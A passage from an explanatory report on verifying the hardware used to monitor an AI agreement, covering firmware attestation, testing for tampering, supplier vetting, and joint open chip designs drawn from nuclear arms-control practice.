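Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can extend *R* in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. Malicious code that starts late in the sequence therefore can't erase the record that it was loaded. Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing one component or swapping the order of two changes the final result.

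Attestation sends that record to the verifier. The verifier first picks a random number it has never used before and sends it to the device. The device signs *R* together with this number, using the secret key in its root of trust. The verifier checks the signature and checks that the number is the one it sent, which prevents the prover from replaying an old report. It also compares *R* with a reference value, the result that approved firmware should give.

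If the measuring code and the key are sound, a match shows that the device loaded the approved files. It doesn't show that the files are harmless, or that nobody has changed the memory since. Eclypsium's attack happens after loading, so it need not alter *R*. Tampering can also go undetected if the measurements cover too little. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that hashing a program's source code will not reveal a change to a setting that determines which library the program loads.

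Reproducible builds let people check that the approved file was compiled from source code they can read. The developer publishes the source, the build instructions, and the exact versions of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) and other tools. The developer must also remove anything that would make two builds differ, such as the compilation time or the order in which the computer read the files. The prover and the verifier each compile the source on their own machines and compare hashes. If both hashes match that of the file on the device, neither side has to trust the vendor's copy. If Alldocube's firmware had been reproducible, outsiders building it from clean source would have produced a file with a different hash from the infected one.

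Matching hashes don't show that the source code is safe. In 2024, a volunteer who had spent years earning trust in the xz project, which maintains a widely used compression library, was found to have hidden a backdoor in its official releases. Several parties compiling the same release would have got the same hash, and all their copies would have contained the backdoor. Reading the code helps, but a skilled programmer can make a harmful line look like an ordinary mistake. Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest were asked to do this in software for checking nuclear warheads.

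FPGA configurations are harder to reproduce independently because the tools usually come from the chip's vendor and are closed-source. If both parties run the same malicious tool, they may get identical files with the same hidden circuit.

### Firmware that reports on itself

Each measurement depends on the code that ran before it, and no earlier code measures the first piece. If an attacker controls that piece, it can report the hash of the approved firmware while running something else, and the root of trust will sign the false value. Baker and colleagues compare this to a problem described in 1984 by Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and added the same alteration to any new compiler it compiled. He could then delete every malicious line from the source code, and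 the backdoor would remain in each new version.

An implant called iLOBleed did something similar on HPE management controllers. According to Moore, when an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. The administrator had no independent way to see which version was running, because the controller itself reported the version number. The implant had been resident since about 2020, and researchers published their discovery in 2021.

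Thompson's attack also affects reproducible builds, since two parties with the same bad compiler will produce the same bad file. To test a suspect compiler A, they can use an unrelated compiler B to compile A's source code, then use the resulting program to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file will match, bit for bit, the file that A produces from its own source. A hidden change would go undetected only if B contained a matching one.

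Baker and colleagues propose checking firmware that measures itself by physically reading its memory. An inspector would take a chip apart layer by layer and image the memory that holds the code, so the result would not depend on the firmware's own report. They suggest limiting this to the first-stage bootloader, which is small, because later measurements can rely on it once the inspector knows what it contains. The process destroys the chip, so it provides no direct evidence about the chip still in use. If the firmware is in a separate memory chip on the board, the inspector can connect a reader to that chip and copy the contents without destroying it, but the copy is accurate only if the memory chip outputs what it actually stores.

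Attestation is still useful without these steps. Baker and colleagues note that it should catch less sophisticated firmware Trojans. For example, if an attacker can alter only the operating system, the changes will show up in the measurements as long as the code that runs earlier is sound.

### When the designer is the suspect

Reference values normally come from the company that designed the device. If that company is working with the prover, it can put a backdoor in the firmware and publish the hash of the backdoored version as the correct one, and every device will then pass the check. The verifier could compute its own reference values from the source code, but some of the code on an AI server may be proprietary to the prover.

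Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the reference values together. The two sides would run a compliant start-up in software that imitates the device and record the resulting hashes, using a system that keeps the prover's code confidential, such as Confidential Computing. But Baker and colleagues also warn that such technology is secure only on hardware that the verifier has other reasons to trust. Producing the reference values on the suspect company's chips would therefore bring back the original problem. A small separate computer that both sides have vetted would avoid it. The joint procedure also determines only which files count as approved, so someone still has to examine them for backdoors.

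The designer's signing key is a related danger, because it could be used to sign a malicious update for a device that was sound when installed. Baker and colleagues say the parties need a secure way to generate keys and to revoke them, which means declaring that devices and inspectors should no longer accept them. Revocation keeps a stolen key from being a permanent weakness, but it works only after someone has noticed the theft, and it does not remove firmware that the key has already authorized. Requiring both the prover and the verifier to sign every update would prevent either from acting alone, but it would also let either block an urgent repair.

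Flaws in boot ROM leave fewer options because no update can fix them. Baker and colleagues cite unpatchable flaws that researchers found in Apple's boot ROM. If such a flaw were found, the verifier would have to stop accepting reports from the affected chips, rely on other monitoring methods or ask the prover to replace the hardware. Replacing a few hundred network taps might be only an inconvenience, but replacing a large fleet of AI chips would be a more serious problem.

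### Keeping the approved firmware running

A device that passes inspection may be running different firmware hours later. The prover could restart it with the approved version before each inspection. Baker and colleagues list several ways to prevent this, each with a weakness.

The first is a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off. Many chips let their owner disable secure boot, and companies that tried to remove the option have left flaws that people exploited.

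A hardware counter could instead record violations. It would go up by one for every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and nothing could lower it. Any increase found at the next inspection would show that the prover had done this. The counter must be large enough not to wrap round to zero. At a billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would wrap after 4.3 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would outlast the hardware. But the counter is part of the chip, so a verifier who distrusts the designer needs evidence that it exists and works as described.

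The verifier could also request attestation at random times. If the prover runs forbidden firmware 1% of the time and cannot predict the requests, 300 requests have about a 95% chance of catching the forbidden firmware at least once. The device must answer faster than the prover could restore the approved firmware, which requires a live connection to the verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that this may be incompatible with an air gap, the practice of keeping sensitive machines off outside networks. A prover worried about leaks might insist on an air gap.

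Electricity meters or other external sensors could give separate evidence that a device stayed on, because a restart long enough to change the firmware might show as a drop in power. But the sensors have their own firmware and calibration, which could also be tampered with, so they help most when they come from a different supplier and share no components with the device they monitor.

### Testing what the device does

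Another approach is to test the device's behaviour instead of relying on what it reports about its firmware. Vavrek and colleagues (journal version 2025) tried this on equipment of the kind inspectors might use to examine nuclear warheads. Their method, *differential fuzz testing*, feeds a device a long list of random inputs, including unusual ones, then repeats the list later. A changed response suggests tampering. The trusted reference is the device's own earlier behaviour, so the method does not need a second device that everyone trusts.

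The test follows the order of a treaty inspection. The inspector picks the random inputs, keeps them secret and records the outputs. The host then takes the equipment away to certify it, which is its best opportunity to tamper. Both sides make the treaty measurement together, and the host hands the equipment back at once so that it has no time to undo any changes. The inspector runs the same inputs again and compares the outputs. The inspector could also do this before the treaty measurement, to catch malicious code that would delete itself afterwards.

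The test device was a gamma-ray detector connected to a small Linux computer, with a caesium-137 source beside it. Each list had 100 measurements of 30 seconds, so it took at least 50 minutes. The random inputs included detector settings and, for one of the two attacks, the computer's clock. Radioactive decay is random, which means that even an untouched detector never gives exactly the same output twice. The team therefore compared each pair of energy spectra with this formula:

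χ²/ν = (1/*J*) Σ (*p* − *p*′)² / (*p* + *p*′)

The detector sorts gamma rays by energy into *J* = 1,024 channels. For each channel, *p* is the first count and *p*′ is the second, and the sum runs over all channels. The result is close to 1 if the two spectra differ only by chance, and much larger if they also differ for another reason.

The team then took the host's role and attacked its own detector in two ways. Both attacks replaced functions in numpy, a common software library, and left the measurement program unchanged, so a hash of that program would still have matched. In the first attack, the malicious code duplicated 10% of the gamma-ray counts, but only between 2 and 3 pm, the agreed time of the inspection. This would let a host remove a tenth of a warhead's radioactive material without lowering the reading. The random clock settings ran from 1 to 4 pm, and 38 of the 100 repeated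 measurements crossed the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none on the unmodified device.

The second attack monitored the total count and added or removed counts whenever the total looked wrong for a genuine warhead. Random detector settings also changed the total, so the malicious code kept interfering during the test. The team had raised the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response drifted more between sessions, and 70 of 100 measurements crossed it. One measurement on the untouched device also crossed it, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

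Both attacks were therefore easy to catch, but the team had chosen test inputs that would trigger them. A shorter time window would have been harder to hit. If the malicious code had been active for only one minute of the three hours, 100 random clock settings would have had roughly a 43% chance of hitting that minute at least once. Inspectors can improve the odds by concentrating the settings around the agreed inspection time, which both they and the host know.

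Vavrek and colleagues expect the method to miss an attack that activates only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, because a test with caesium would never trigger it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars worked on the same principle, detecting emissions tests and reducing pollution only while they lasted. Inspectors could test with uranium and plutonium sources, but these are harder to handle. Vavrek and colleagues also suggest recording how much computing time the device uses, since malicious code may need extra computation to edit data convincingly.

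Another difficulty is that this detector is sensitive to temperature. The team ran both lists in the same place within a few hours, but a real device might spend weeks in the host's country between tests. A higher alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but also hide small changes. The method is also less useful for an information barrier, which measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result, because that result may be as short as one bit.

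The method also cannot find a backdoor that was present before the first test, because the altered device would give the same results both times and the inspector would have recorded malicious behaviour as normal. The method is therefore better suited to hardware that the verifier bought from a trusted supplier and then handed to the prover than to a chip the prover supplied.

The method would be simpler to apply to a network tap that hashes traffic. The same packets should always give the same hashes, so the verifier could replay a secret list of random packets and look for any difference, without using statistics or accounting for temperature. The test would detect a tap that dropped one packet in a thousand, but it would almost certainly miss one that ignored only packets with a particular eight-byte mark.

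## The case for vetted suppliers and monitored factories

An attacker needs access to a chip or circuit board to tamper with it. An engineer who hides a function in a licensed design block must be able to edit its code, and a foundry worker who changes a mask needs the layout files. The NSA had to divert shipments of Cisco equipment before it could open them. People who favour vetting therefore want to control who has access to a device at every stage, check those people and their employers, and record each step.

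Vetting suppliers and monitoring factories has an advantage over testing. A tester has to find the Trojan, and an attacker can make that almost arbitrarily hard by lengthening the trigger. Keeping the attacker out works against every kind of Trojan, including kinds nobody has thought of yet and changes as subtle as an altered dopant. If an attacker does get through, the monitoring record gives investigators a list of names and times. But there is a lot to record. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), citing the OECD, reports that chip production can involve more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

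### Checking suppliers and parts

A buyer starts by finding out who owns a supplier, where its factories are and which firms it buys from. According to Siemens' *Security throughout the semiconductor lifecycle*, US defence law required military chips to meet supply-chain standards by January 2023, including standards on where the chips are made and who owns the company. Auditors then check the supplier's claims on site. They might compare the staff list with the door logs of the rooms where engineers handle layout files.

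The staff list does not include outside vendors, who often need privileged access to maintain, calibrate or repair the factory's machines. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, reports a warning from NY CREATES, a chip research centre in New York State, that these vendors are among the riskiest points of exposure. A vetting programme has to cover them and their employers as well.

*Traceability* means following each part from raw wafer to finished device. In a typical scheme, every firm that handles the part signs an entry in the part's record and includes the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can change an earlier entry without detection. SEMI also describes signatures that tie the design files and manufacturing data to the finished silicon, with independent auditors to check the result.

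A signature shows who made an entry, but the entry may still be false. A worker who swaps one wafer for another can sign for the original, and anyone can copy a serial number from one package to another. A *physically unclonable function*, a circuit that turns tiny accidental differences between chips into a number unique to each chip, is harder to copy. Nobody can work out the number from the design files. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), from a US defence industry association, notes that Xilinx and Intel already used such circuits in mass-produced FPGAs. A buyer could record each chip's number at the factory and check it on delivery to catch a substitute. This check would miss an added part, as in the tampered Ledger wallets, whose secure chips were genuine and could have had perfect records.

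Buyers also inspect parts on arrival, mainly for counterfeits. They look for altered markings, compare X-rays with those of a known good part and run electrical tests. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, point out that discarded chips often end up in new hardware, where they perform worse than new chips. Inspection catches these recycled chips fairly well because a used chip tends to show signs of age. But a chip that left the genuine factory with a Trojan inside has the right age, markings and package, so it would pass inspection.

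### Accredited foundries

The United States has tried to control access to chip manufacture through its Trusted Foundry programme, which dates from 2004. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits the factories. Under the rules that NDIA described in 2017, custom chips for important military systems had to come from accredited suppliers. To protect the designs, the factories follow either arms-export rules, which restrict foreigners' access, or the procedures for classified work.

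NDIA describes how a chip layout could be stolen or altered without these protections. A customer can sign and encrypt the layout before sending it, but the foundry has to decrypt the file and change it, adjusting shapes to compensate for printing distortions and adding filler metal to keep the surface flat. The files that drive the mask-making machines therefore never match the customer's layout exactly, and comparing hashes can't distinguish these routine changes from a malicious one. A thief could copy the layout at any of several points, alter it, and try to substitute the altered version when the foundry replaces worn masks. If only the mask maker is accredited, someone at the foundry could still reconstruct the design from stolen wafers.

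The programme has struggled to keep up with commercial chip technology. For its first ten years, only IBM offered accredited production of mainstream digital chips below 90 nm. IBM then agreed to sell its chip division to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. The Pentagon kept its access by having GlobalFoundries run the plant through a US subsidiary. In July 2017, that plant's 32 nm process was the most advanced in the programme, while commercial foundries had reached 14 nm. Military orders are a very small part of the chip market, so foundries have little commercial reason to accept the programme's restrictions. An agency verifying an AI agreement would probably order even fewer chips.

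Old processes are adequate for some verification hardware, such as a chip that signs a sensor's readings, but AI chips need the newest transistors. Baker and colleagues warn that tightening the security features inside an AI chip might mean delaying the whole chip or changing its supply chain, which would go against the maker's commercial interests. Accredited foundries are therefore much better suited to making separate taps and sensors than features inside the AI chips.

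A factory's location also gives limited protection. Hicks, a specialist interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, said it would be unrealistic to expect a factory in the US to be free of spies or of staff whom a foreign state can pressure. Another NDIA white paper applies *zero trust* to hardware, meaning that no component or person is trusted by default. On this view, a supplier's accreditation is one piece of evidence, and the buyer still has to verify the product and watch for signs of tampering.

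### Dividing a design between factories

Split manufacturing is meant to let a buyer use a foundry it distrusts. NYU's *Hardware Security* describes dividing a chip into parts for separate foundries, so that no foundry sees the complete design. In the usual version, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A second foundry that the buyer trusts, which can have older equipment, adds the upper wiring.

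The first foundry then sees many similar gates without knowing exactly how they connect. An attacker who wants to alter a particular memory element among 1,000 identical ones, with no clue which it is, has a 0.1% chance of picking it in one guess. But design software tends to place connected gates close together, and researchers have used patterns like this to infer missing wires. If the attacker can narrow the choice to five elements, the chance rises to 20%.

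NDIA judged in 2017 that split manufacturing with a distrusted first foundry would not be practical soon, because each pair of foundries in effect creates a new manufacturing process. The foundries' masks must line up, their materials must be thermally compatible, and customers need circuit blocks tested on the combined process. One executive told NDIA that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing such blocks for one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC. The two foundries would also have to share process details that they normally guard closely.

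NDIA was more hopeful about dividing the work among several complete chips from different factories, with final assembly at a trusted plant. This makes the hardware somewhat slower, increases its power use, and exposes connections that used to be inside one chip. The wallet implants exploited such a connection, between the secure chip and the screen.

*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) compares several other methods, which hide the design from particular people. *Layout camouflaging* makes different gates look alike, which hinders a customer who takes the chip apart but not the foundry, which has to know which gates to build. *Logic locking* adds gates that keep the chip from working correctly until someone loads a secret key. This protects the design from the foundry as long as the key stays secret.

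### Which insiders can defeat which controls

Rekhi and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Maryland examined how much worse an attack becomes when insiders at different stages cooperate. They considered three insiders who could put a Trojan into a chip: the designer, the manufacturer, and the integrator who combines the design with licensed blocks. They rated the severity of an attack by all three together as 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters most because they know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. A manufacturer has to add parts to a finished layout, where they are easier to find.

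These figures only rank the combinations, and they are based on the team's judgement rather than experiments. The reasoning also underrates some foundry attacks, such as dopant changes, which add no parts, and the A2 Trojan, which adds very few. Rekhi and colleagues call testing a critical stage because corrupting it could let untested chips reach the market, but their Trojan scale doesn't include the tester.

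Several parties could defeat logic locking. The designer has the unlocked design and the person who loads the keys has the keys, so either can leak the secret alone. The foundry has neither, but it can compare the locked circuit with designs it has seen before. Someone with a working chip can feed it inputs and study the outputs, and if they also have access to the chip's internal test connections, they can use a mathematical solver to find the key. The foundry and the person with the chip are more dangerous together, because the foundry knows how such circuits normally look and the person with the chip can test guesses. Under an international agreement, both could easily be on the prover's side, since the prover has the device in its building and the prover's government may control the foundry.

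The same reasoning about knowledge and access applies to other controls:

| Control | What it is meant to stop | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Chips that don't meet their specification | The designer alone, with a rare trigger; any of the three insiders with the tester's help |
| Logic locking | A foundry that reads or copies the design | The designer or key loader alone; the foundry with someone who has a working chip |
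| Split manufacturing | A targeted change by the first foundry | The first foundry with the second, or with anyone who has the full layout |
| Signed production records | Secret substitutions | The worker who makes the swap, with whoever checks the entry |
| Comparing a finished chip with its layout | Changes at the foundry | The designer alone; the foundry with whoever selects or examines the chip |

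A dishonest designer can defeat three of these five controls without help, so strict monitoring of the factory does little against that threat. The person who loads the keys can also defeat logic locking without help. The remaining attacks in the table need at least two people. Ordinary vetting relies on it being difficult and risky to recruit them all, but a government can order them to cooperate.

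### Layered checks for the most important chips

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this approach that could work between rival states. Their threat model covers attacks from design through manufacturing. According to Cankaya and colleagues, these include malicious licensed blocks, dopant changes and the substitution of a chip inside its package, none of which can be patched after installation. Ilhan and colleagues reviewed existing countermeasures and found that none is enough by itself. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for products where a successful attack would do the most harm.

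Layered checks help greatly if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a Trojan one time in five. If the misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the same insider can disable all three, the second and third checks add nothing against that insider. Some Trojans inserted at the foundry could also escape every layer without help from an insider at a later stage. An altered dopant can leave the chip's functional tests, production record and package looking normal, so at least one check must be able to detect altered dopants.

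Ranking chips by importance keeps the cost down. NDIA recommended a similar system for military chips in 2017, with three levels based on the harm a compromise would cause and the threat where the chip would operate. It estimated that writing the rules would take three to five person-years of work over one year. After that, each custom chip would need one person-year from the contractor and another from the agency. Taking apart and imaging a sample chip, perhaps once per production batch, would cost a further $100,000 to $500,000 each time.

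In a network tap, the top level would include the processor that computes the hashes and any chip that holds a signing key. Anything on the path between the incoming data and the hash processor also belongs there, however cheap it is, because the wallet implants left the secure chip unaltered. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a part on that path. The implants are also a reason for caution about putting even a simple power regulator at the bottom level.

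Ilhan and colleagues also want to overcome the industry's secrecy, using neutral verification authorities and ways to share production data without revealing trade secrets. For example, a foundry might let a program compare its measurements with the agreed layout and release only the result. But the measurements would still come from the foundry's own machines, so a foundry under government orders could supply data from a clean wafer while selling chips from another. Preventing this would require someone independent to confirm that the data and the chips came from the same wafer.

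### A supplier that only one side trusts

Suppose a US company builds a network tap for a data centre in China, using an accredited foundry and staff with security clearances. US officials would see the clearances as evidence of loyalty, which is why Chinese officials would distrust the same people. The foundry's limits on foreign access would make this worse, because they would probably keep Chinese inspectors out. If a Chinese company built the tap under equally strict rules, US officials would have the same problem. More thorough vetting by one side can't fix this, since the other side mainly worries about the government that does the vetting.

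Even friendly governments have trouble agreeing on what makes a chip trusted. *Trusted Chips*, a paper from the US think tank CSIS, warns that the term "trusted chips" means different things to different stakeholders in discussions among the United States and its allies. It recommends that these countries agree on specific policy objectives rather than on a definition.

Vetting can still help rivals against attackers they both fear. Neither the prover nor the verifier wants a criminal group or a third state to put a radio in the tap, so both have reason to accept checks on resellers and a signed record of each shipment. In the wallet thefts, better records of each box might at least have shown where the tampered devices entered the supply chain.

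One reply to the main objection is for each side to vet its own device. The prover and the verifier would each install a tap from suppliers they trust and read the same traffic, perhaps with the taps arranged so that they can check each other. If both sides have suitable suppliers, most of the extra time would go to qualifying them. A state that needed a new foundry would wait much longer. Semiconductor Engineering quotes an estimate of at least five years between a US decision to fund domestic factories and the first chips. The factories could keep their methods secret, but the prover would have to accept a closed foreign device, so the conflict between authentication and certification would remain.

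Alternatively, both sides could watch one production line. They would agree on the layout, check the foundry's routine changes to it, track the masks and wafers under joint seals, and attend packaging and the loading of keys. Automated comparison could reduce the work. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021), describes building three-dimensional images from measurements taken during production and comparing them with images built from the design. This could expose a swapped or additional mask if both sides trust the measuring machines.

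Small devices make joint observation more practical. Roughly 2,700 chips measuring 5 mm on each side fit on a standard 300 mm wafer, so about four or five wafers could supply the chips for 10,000 taps, even with some waste. Only about 60 large AI chips of about 800 mm² fit on the same wafer, so four million of them would need more than 60,000 wafers. Two delegations could follow a handful of wafers closely, but following the output of the AI chip industry would require a permanent presence in several factories.

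Even the small batch would take time, because wafers on an advanced line commonly spend two or three months in the factory, and a design correction could mean starting again. Factories run day and night, so staffing one post takes at least 4.2 full-time workers (168 hours a week divided by 40). A side covering 20 posts would need 84 people, before allowing for holidays or travel. It could cover fewer posts by keeping the wafers under seal whenever a machine was not working on them.

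The greater drawback of monitoring factories may be that it exposes their secrets. *How non-disclosure agreements hinder chip research*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news magazine, Cursor, reports that commercial foundries make academic researchers sign confidentiality agreements, so journal reviewers can't check essential details of the chips they assess. Inspectors from a rival state would see much more than those reviewers, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chipmaking technology. Older production lines have fewer secrets worth protecting, which is another reason to build taps and sensors on mature processes.

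Joint observation would also have to begin before the factory received the layout, because watching production can't reveal a backdoor in the design. Each side would need to read and understand the design first.

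## The case for joint and open designs

If the prover and the verifier must both understand a design before manufacturing starts, they could develop it together. Vetting requires each side to trust people the other side chose, but with a joint design, each side's own engineers review every part and reject anything they can't explain. The two sides can also publish the design so that other states and independent researchers can look for faults both teams missed.

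Tampering is much easier to find when inspectors have the complete design, because they can look for differences from it instead of trying to recognise a malicious part among hundreds of unfamiliar ones. An extra chip is suspicious, whatever it does, because it is not on the drawing. An attacker must then either hide the change in the design itself, which a rival's engineers are reading, or make a physical change too subtle for inspectors to notice.

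### Rules for equipment that a rival builds

Around 2000, Russia was due to build measuring equipment for a plutonium store at Mayak, and the United States would have to rely on the results. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001), written at a US national laboratory, describes how the equipment would have to be designed for US inspectors to trust those results. It concludes that the only way to authenticate the equipment was "complete openness in all hardware and software".

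They worried most about a hidden switch, which works like a Trojan's trigger and makes the device approve a false item when the host sends a secret signal. The signal could be hard to notice, such as how long an operator holds down a button, the gap between two presses, the number in a canister's bar code, or the canister's weight.

Many of their rules remove places where such a switch could be. Designers should connect unused input lines to ground, so that no signal can enter through them, and include no more memory than the approved program needs. They should use printed circuit boards, because an inspector would have to test hand-made wiring one connection at a time. The program should preferably run without an operating system, since a hidden change in something as large as Windows would be almost impossible to detect. If the device has an open mode for tests and a secure mode for classified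 measurements, it must not be able to detect which mode it is in. Otherwise it could work correctly only in tests, as the emissions controls in Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

The documents matter as much as the device. The host would hand over commented source code and everything the US team needed to reproduce the build exactly, including a copy of the compiler. It would also supply the layout, masks and production data for any custom chip, and the lot numbers of bought parts. This is expensive, but Geelhood and colleagues point out that if the verifier can't trust the equipment, it would be cheaper to accept the host's word about the plutonium.

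### The Los Alamos procedure

Full documents do not settle who inspects the device last. The International Atomic Energy Agency usually builds its own instruments and then lets the host certify them. In other projects the host built the system, and the monitoring party got a chance, often a very limited one, to authenticate it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a procedure at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that lets both sides gain confidence in the same device:

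1. Both parties develop the system together, share the building and testing as far as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies in private.
3. The monitoring party picks one copy at random for use and one or more to take home. The rest stay under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitoring party examines the copies it took home in any way it likes, including by taking them apart.
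5. Both parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

Suppose the two sides build 20 network taps. The prover's engineers spend a month with all 20 and certify them. The verifier then chooses one to install and three to ship home and dismantle, leaving 16 spares. The verifier never has private access to the installed tap, so the prover's certification still holds. The prover had private access to every tap, but it could not know which one the verifier would install and which it would dismantle. Finding three clean taps gives only probabilistic evidence that the installed one is clean, and the strength of that evidence also depends on whether the examination would detect tampering.

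The procedure relies on both sides keeping custody records. The host must be sure that nobody touches a copy between certification and use. The monitoring party must watch the chosen copy from selection onward and guard the others until they reach its laboratory. This might take days for a warhead inspection, but a tap would stay in the prover's building for years. The verifier would need seals or cameras on it throughout, and would have to repeat the selection whenever a tap failed or needed a new part.

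Joint testing is easier for a tap than for a warhead detector. Testing the detector properly requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the host owns and controls. A pulse generator could imitate the detector's signals, but that test would leave the detector itself untested. A tap can be tested with ordinary network traffic, and either side can produce as much of it as it wants.

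MacArthur and colleagues add a rule that neither party may put a "black box" into the design, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element that the other party doesn't fully understand. A sealed off-the-shelf module is a black box even if both sides know it is there. Read strictly, the rule would exclude nearly every modern processor and any FPGA whose configuration file the inspectors can't read.

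The host and the monitoring party want largely the same things from a design. Of the 14 general design principles on the Los Alamos list, ten serve both authentication and certification, including simplicity, modular construction and complete documentation. Only the host insists on two others, which keep secrets from leaking when the device fails or is switched off. Protection against unauthorised access and features that reveal tampering matter mainly to the monitoring party, because the device sits in the host's building.

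But the procedure assumes that both governments want the agreement to succeed, and its designers left uncommitted parties out of scope. Either government can veto a design, which protects both from a bad one. A government that wanted to delay inspections could use this veto to reject one design after another.

### What the nuclear projects built

AVNG, a Russian system for measuring plutonium behind an information barrier, was the closest that Russia and the United States came to joint development. Specialists from both countries presented nine papers on it at a conference in 2010. MacArthur and colleagues say that the work explored some of the issues of joint development but was not truly joint.

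Britain and Norway went further with a simpler device. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo followed the project as independent observers and described it in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Engineers from the two countries built an information barrier from standard commercial parts and avoided complex computation. It measured gamma rays, showed a green or red light, and then deleted everything. Before use, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could then check the one it had removed. After use, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The project later released a design document for the barrier's software.

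The device was a proof of concept that could detect only whether cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope standing in for weapons material, was present. In the project's 2009 exercise, the two teams only pretended to authenticate their equipment because, as Cliff and colleagues report, doing it properly was too difficult. Nobody tried to cheat. The project is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state and an allied state without nuclear weapons can design a device together, but it didn't test whether the design would have exposed a hidden change.

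*Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser at Princeton University, describes a low-cost information barrier for outside researchers to study and attack. The device, called IBX, compares the gamma rays from an inspected object with a template recorded from a trusted one. Half of 100 one-minute trials used a cobalt-60 source that matched the template, and the other half added a weak caesium-137 source, which raised the count by about 7%. IBX could reliably distinguish the two. The comparison took about five lines of code, so a reviewer could check it in minutes. Kütt and colleagues note that more sensitive methods would need more complex software. The designer of a power sensor for AI chips would face the same trade-off between sensitivity and simplicity.

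The device cost about $700. Its software was open, and so was one of its two circuit boards. The other board was a Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer whose makers had advertised it as an open instrument but had not published the full hardware design. Its main chip, from Xilinx, combined two processor cores with an FPGA. The detector's high-voltage supply was also closed. The device ran Linux and Python scripts, although Geelhood and colleagues had warned against operating systems 15 years earlier. Kütt and colleagues called the Red Pitaya an interim solution and wanted to move to a fully open platform. Their later IBX II used a 6502, a processor from the 1970s.

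Even in a project devoted to openness, nobody could fully inspect the processor. The team could publish the circuit board's design because it had drawn the board itself, but to make the processor open too, it would have needed one whose maker had published the design.

### What "open" means for a chip

Chip companies use "open" for very different amounts of disclosure. A scale published by SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, starts with an open instruction set, the list of commands that a processor accepts. RISC-V is the best-known example. Any company may build a RISC-V processor and keep the circuit secret, so the label barely helps an inspector. The scale then moves up to open source code and then to open design tools. *The State of Open Silicon*, a set of slides, adds the layout file.

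| What the designer publishes | What it contains | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The commands a processor accepts | Write test programs |
| Source code in a hardware language | What the circuit should do | Look for backdoors in the design |
| Netlist | The gates and their connections | Check a circuit recovered from a chip |
| Layout file | Every shape on every layer | Compare it with images of a chip |
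| Process design kit | The factory's rules, and what each layer is made of | Interpret the layout |
| Design tools | The programs that turn source code into a layout | Repeat the conversion and compare results |

Companies advertise open source code more than any other form of openness, but the code doesn't describe the physical chip. For example, one short line in a hardware language can define a circuit that outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1, or if *c* is 1. A design tool might build this circuit from an AND gate and an OR gate, or from two NAND gates and an inverter, which may be smaller or faster in that factory's process. An inspector who expects two gates and finds three therefore can't tell from that whether the chip was tampered with. The tool makes such choices for every part of the chip, and also decides where to place each gate and how to route the wires. A new version of the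 tool, or a different setting, can change the entire layout.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this argument in "A Shallow Dive into Open-source Chip Design", posted on 26 November 2026, after the implants in Ledger and Trezor wallets came to light. He expects later attackers to replace the genuine chip with a near-identical one instead of adding a board. As CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs* reports, he wrote that source code in Verilog, a common hardware language, lets other engineers recreate a chip's functions but not check an existing chip. To check a chip, auditors need its layout, usually a GDS file, so they can compare it with images of the silicon.

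Buterin also wants designers to make chips easier to inspect. His suggestions, reported in Minfin's *Чипы могут воровать криптовалюту незаметно* (2026), include dividing the logic into blocks that people can test separately and making the physical structure easier to examine. Geelhood and colleagues had asked for much the same in circuit boards.

*Reverse engineering an ASIC*, by van Driel and Post, explains that without a key, a layout file is just polygons, and the reader can't tell which are metal and which are silicon. The key is the factory's *process design kit*, which also contains the rules for drawing shapes and usually comes with ready-made gates. Most factories release their kits only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so a designer who published a complete chip design would often be breaking a contract with the factory.

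### Can strangers read a layout?

In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published the layout file of a small chip, without the source code or netlist, and invited the public to work out what the chip did. According to Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle*, about 400 entries arrived from more than 30 countries, some from high-school students and retirees. Most solvers combined free tools with their own programs, many of them written by AI. They extracted the gates from the shapes in the layout, simulated the circuit and found that it checked answers to a logic puzzle.

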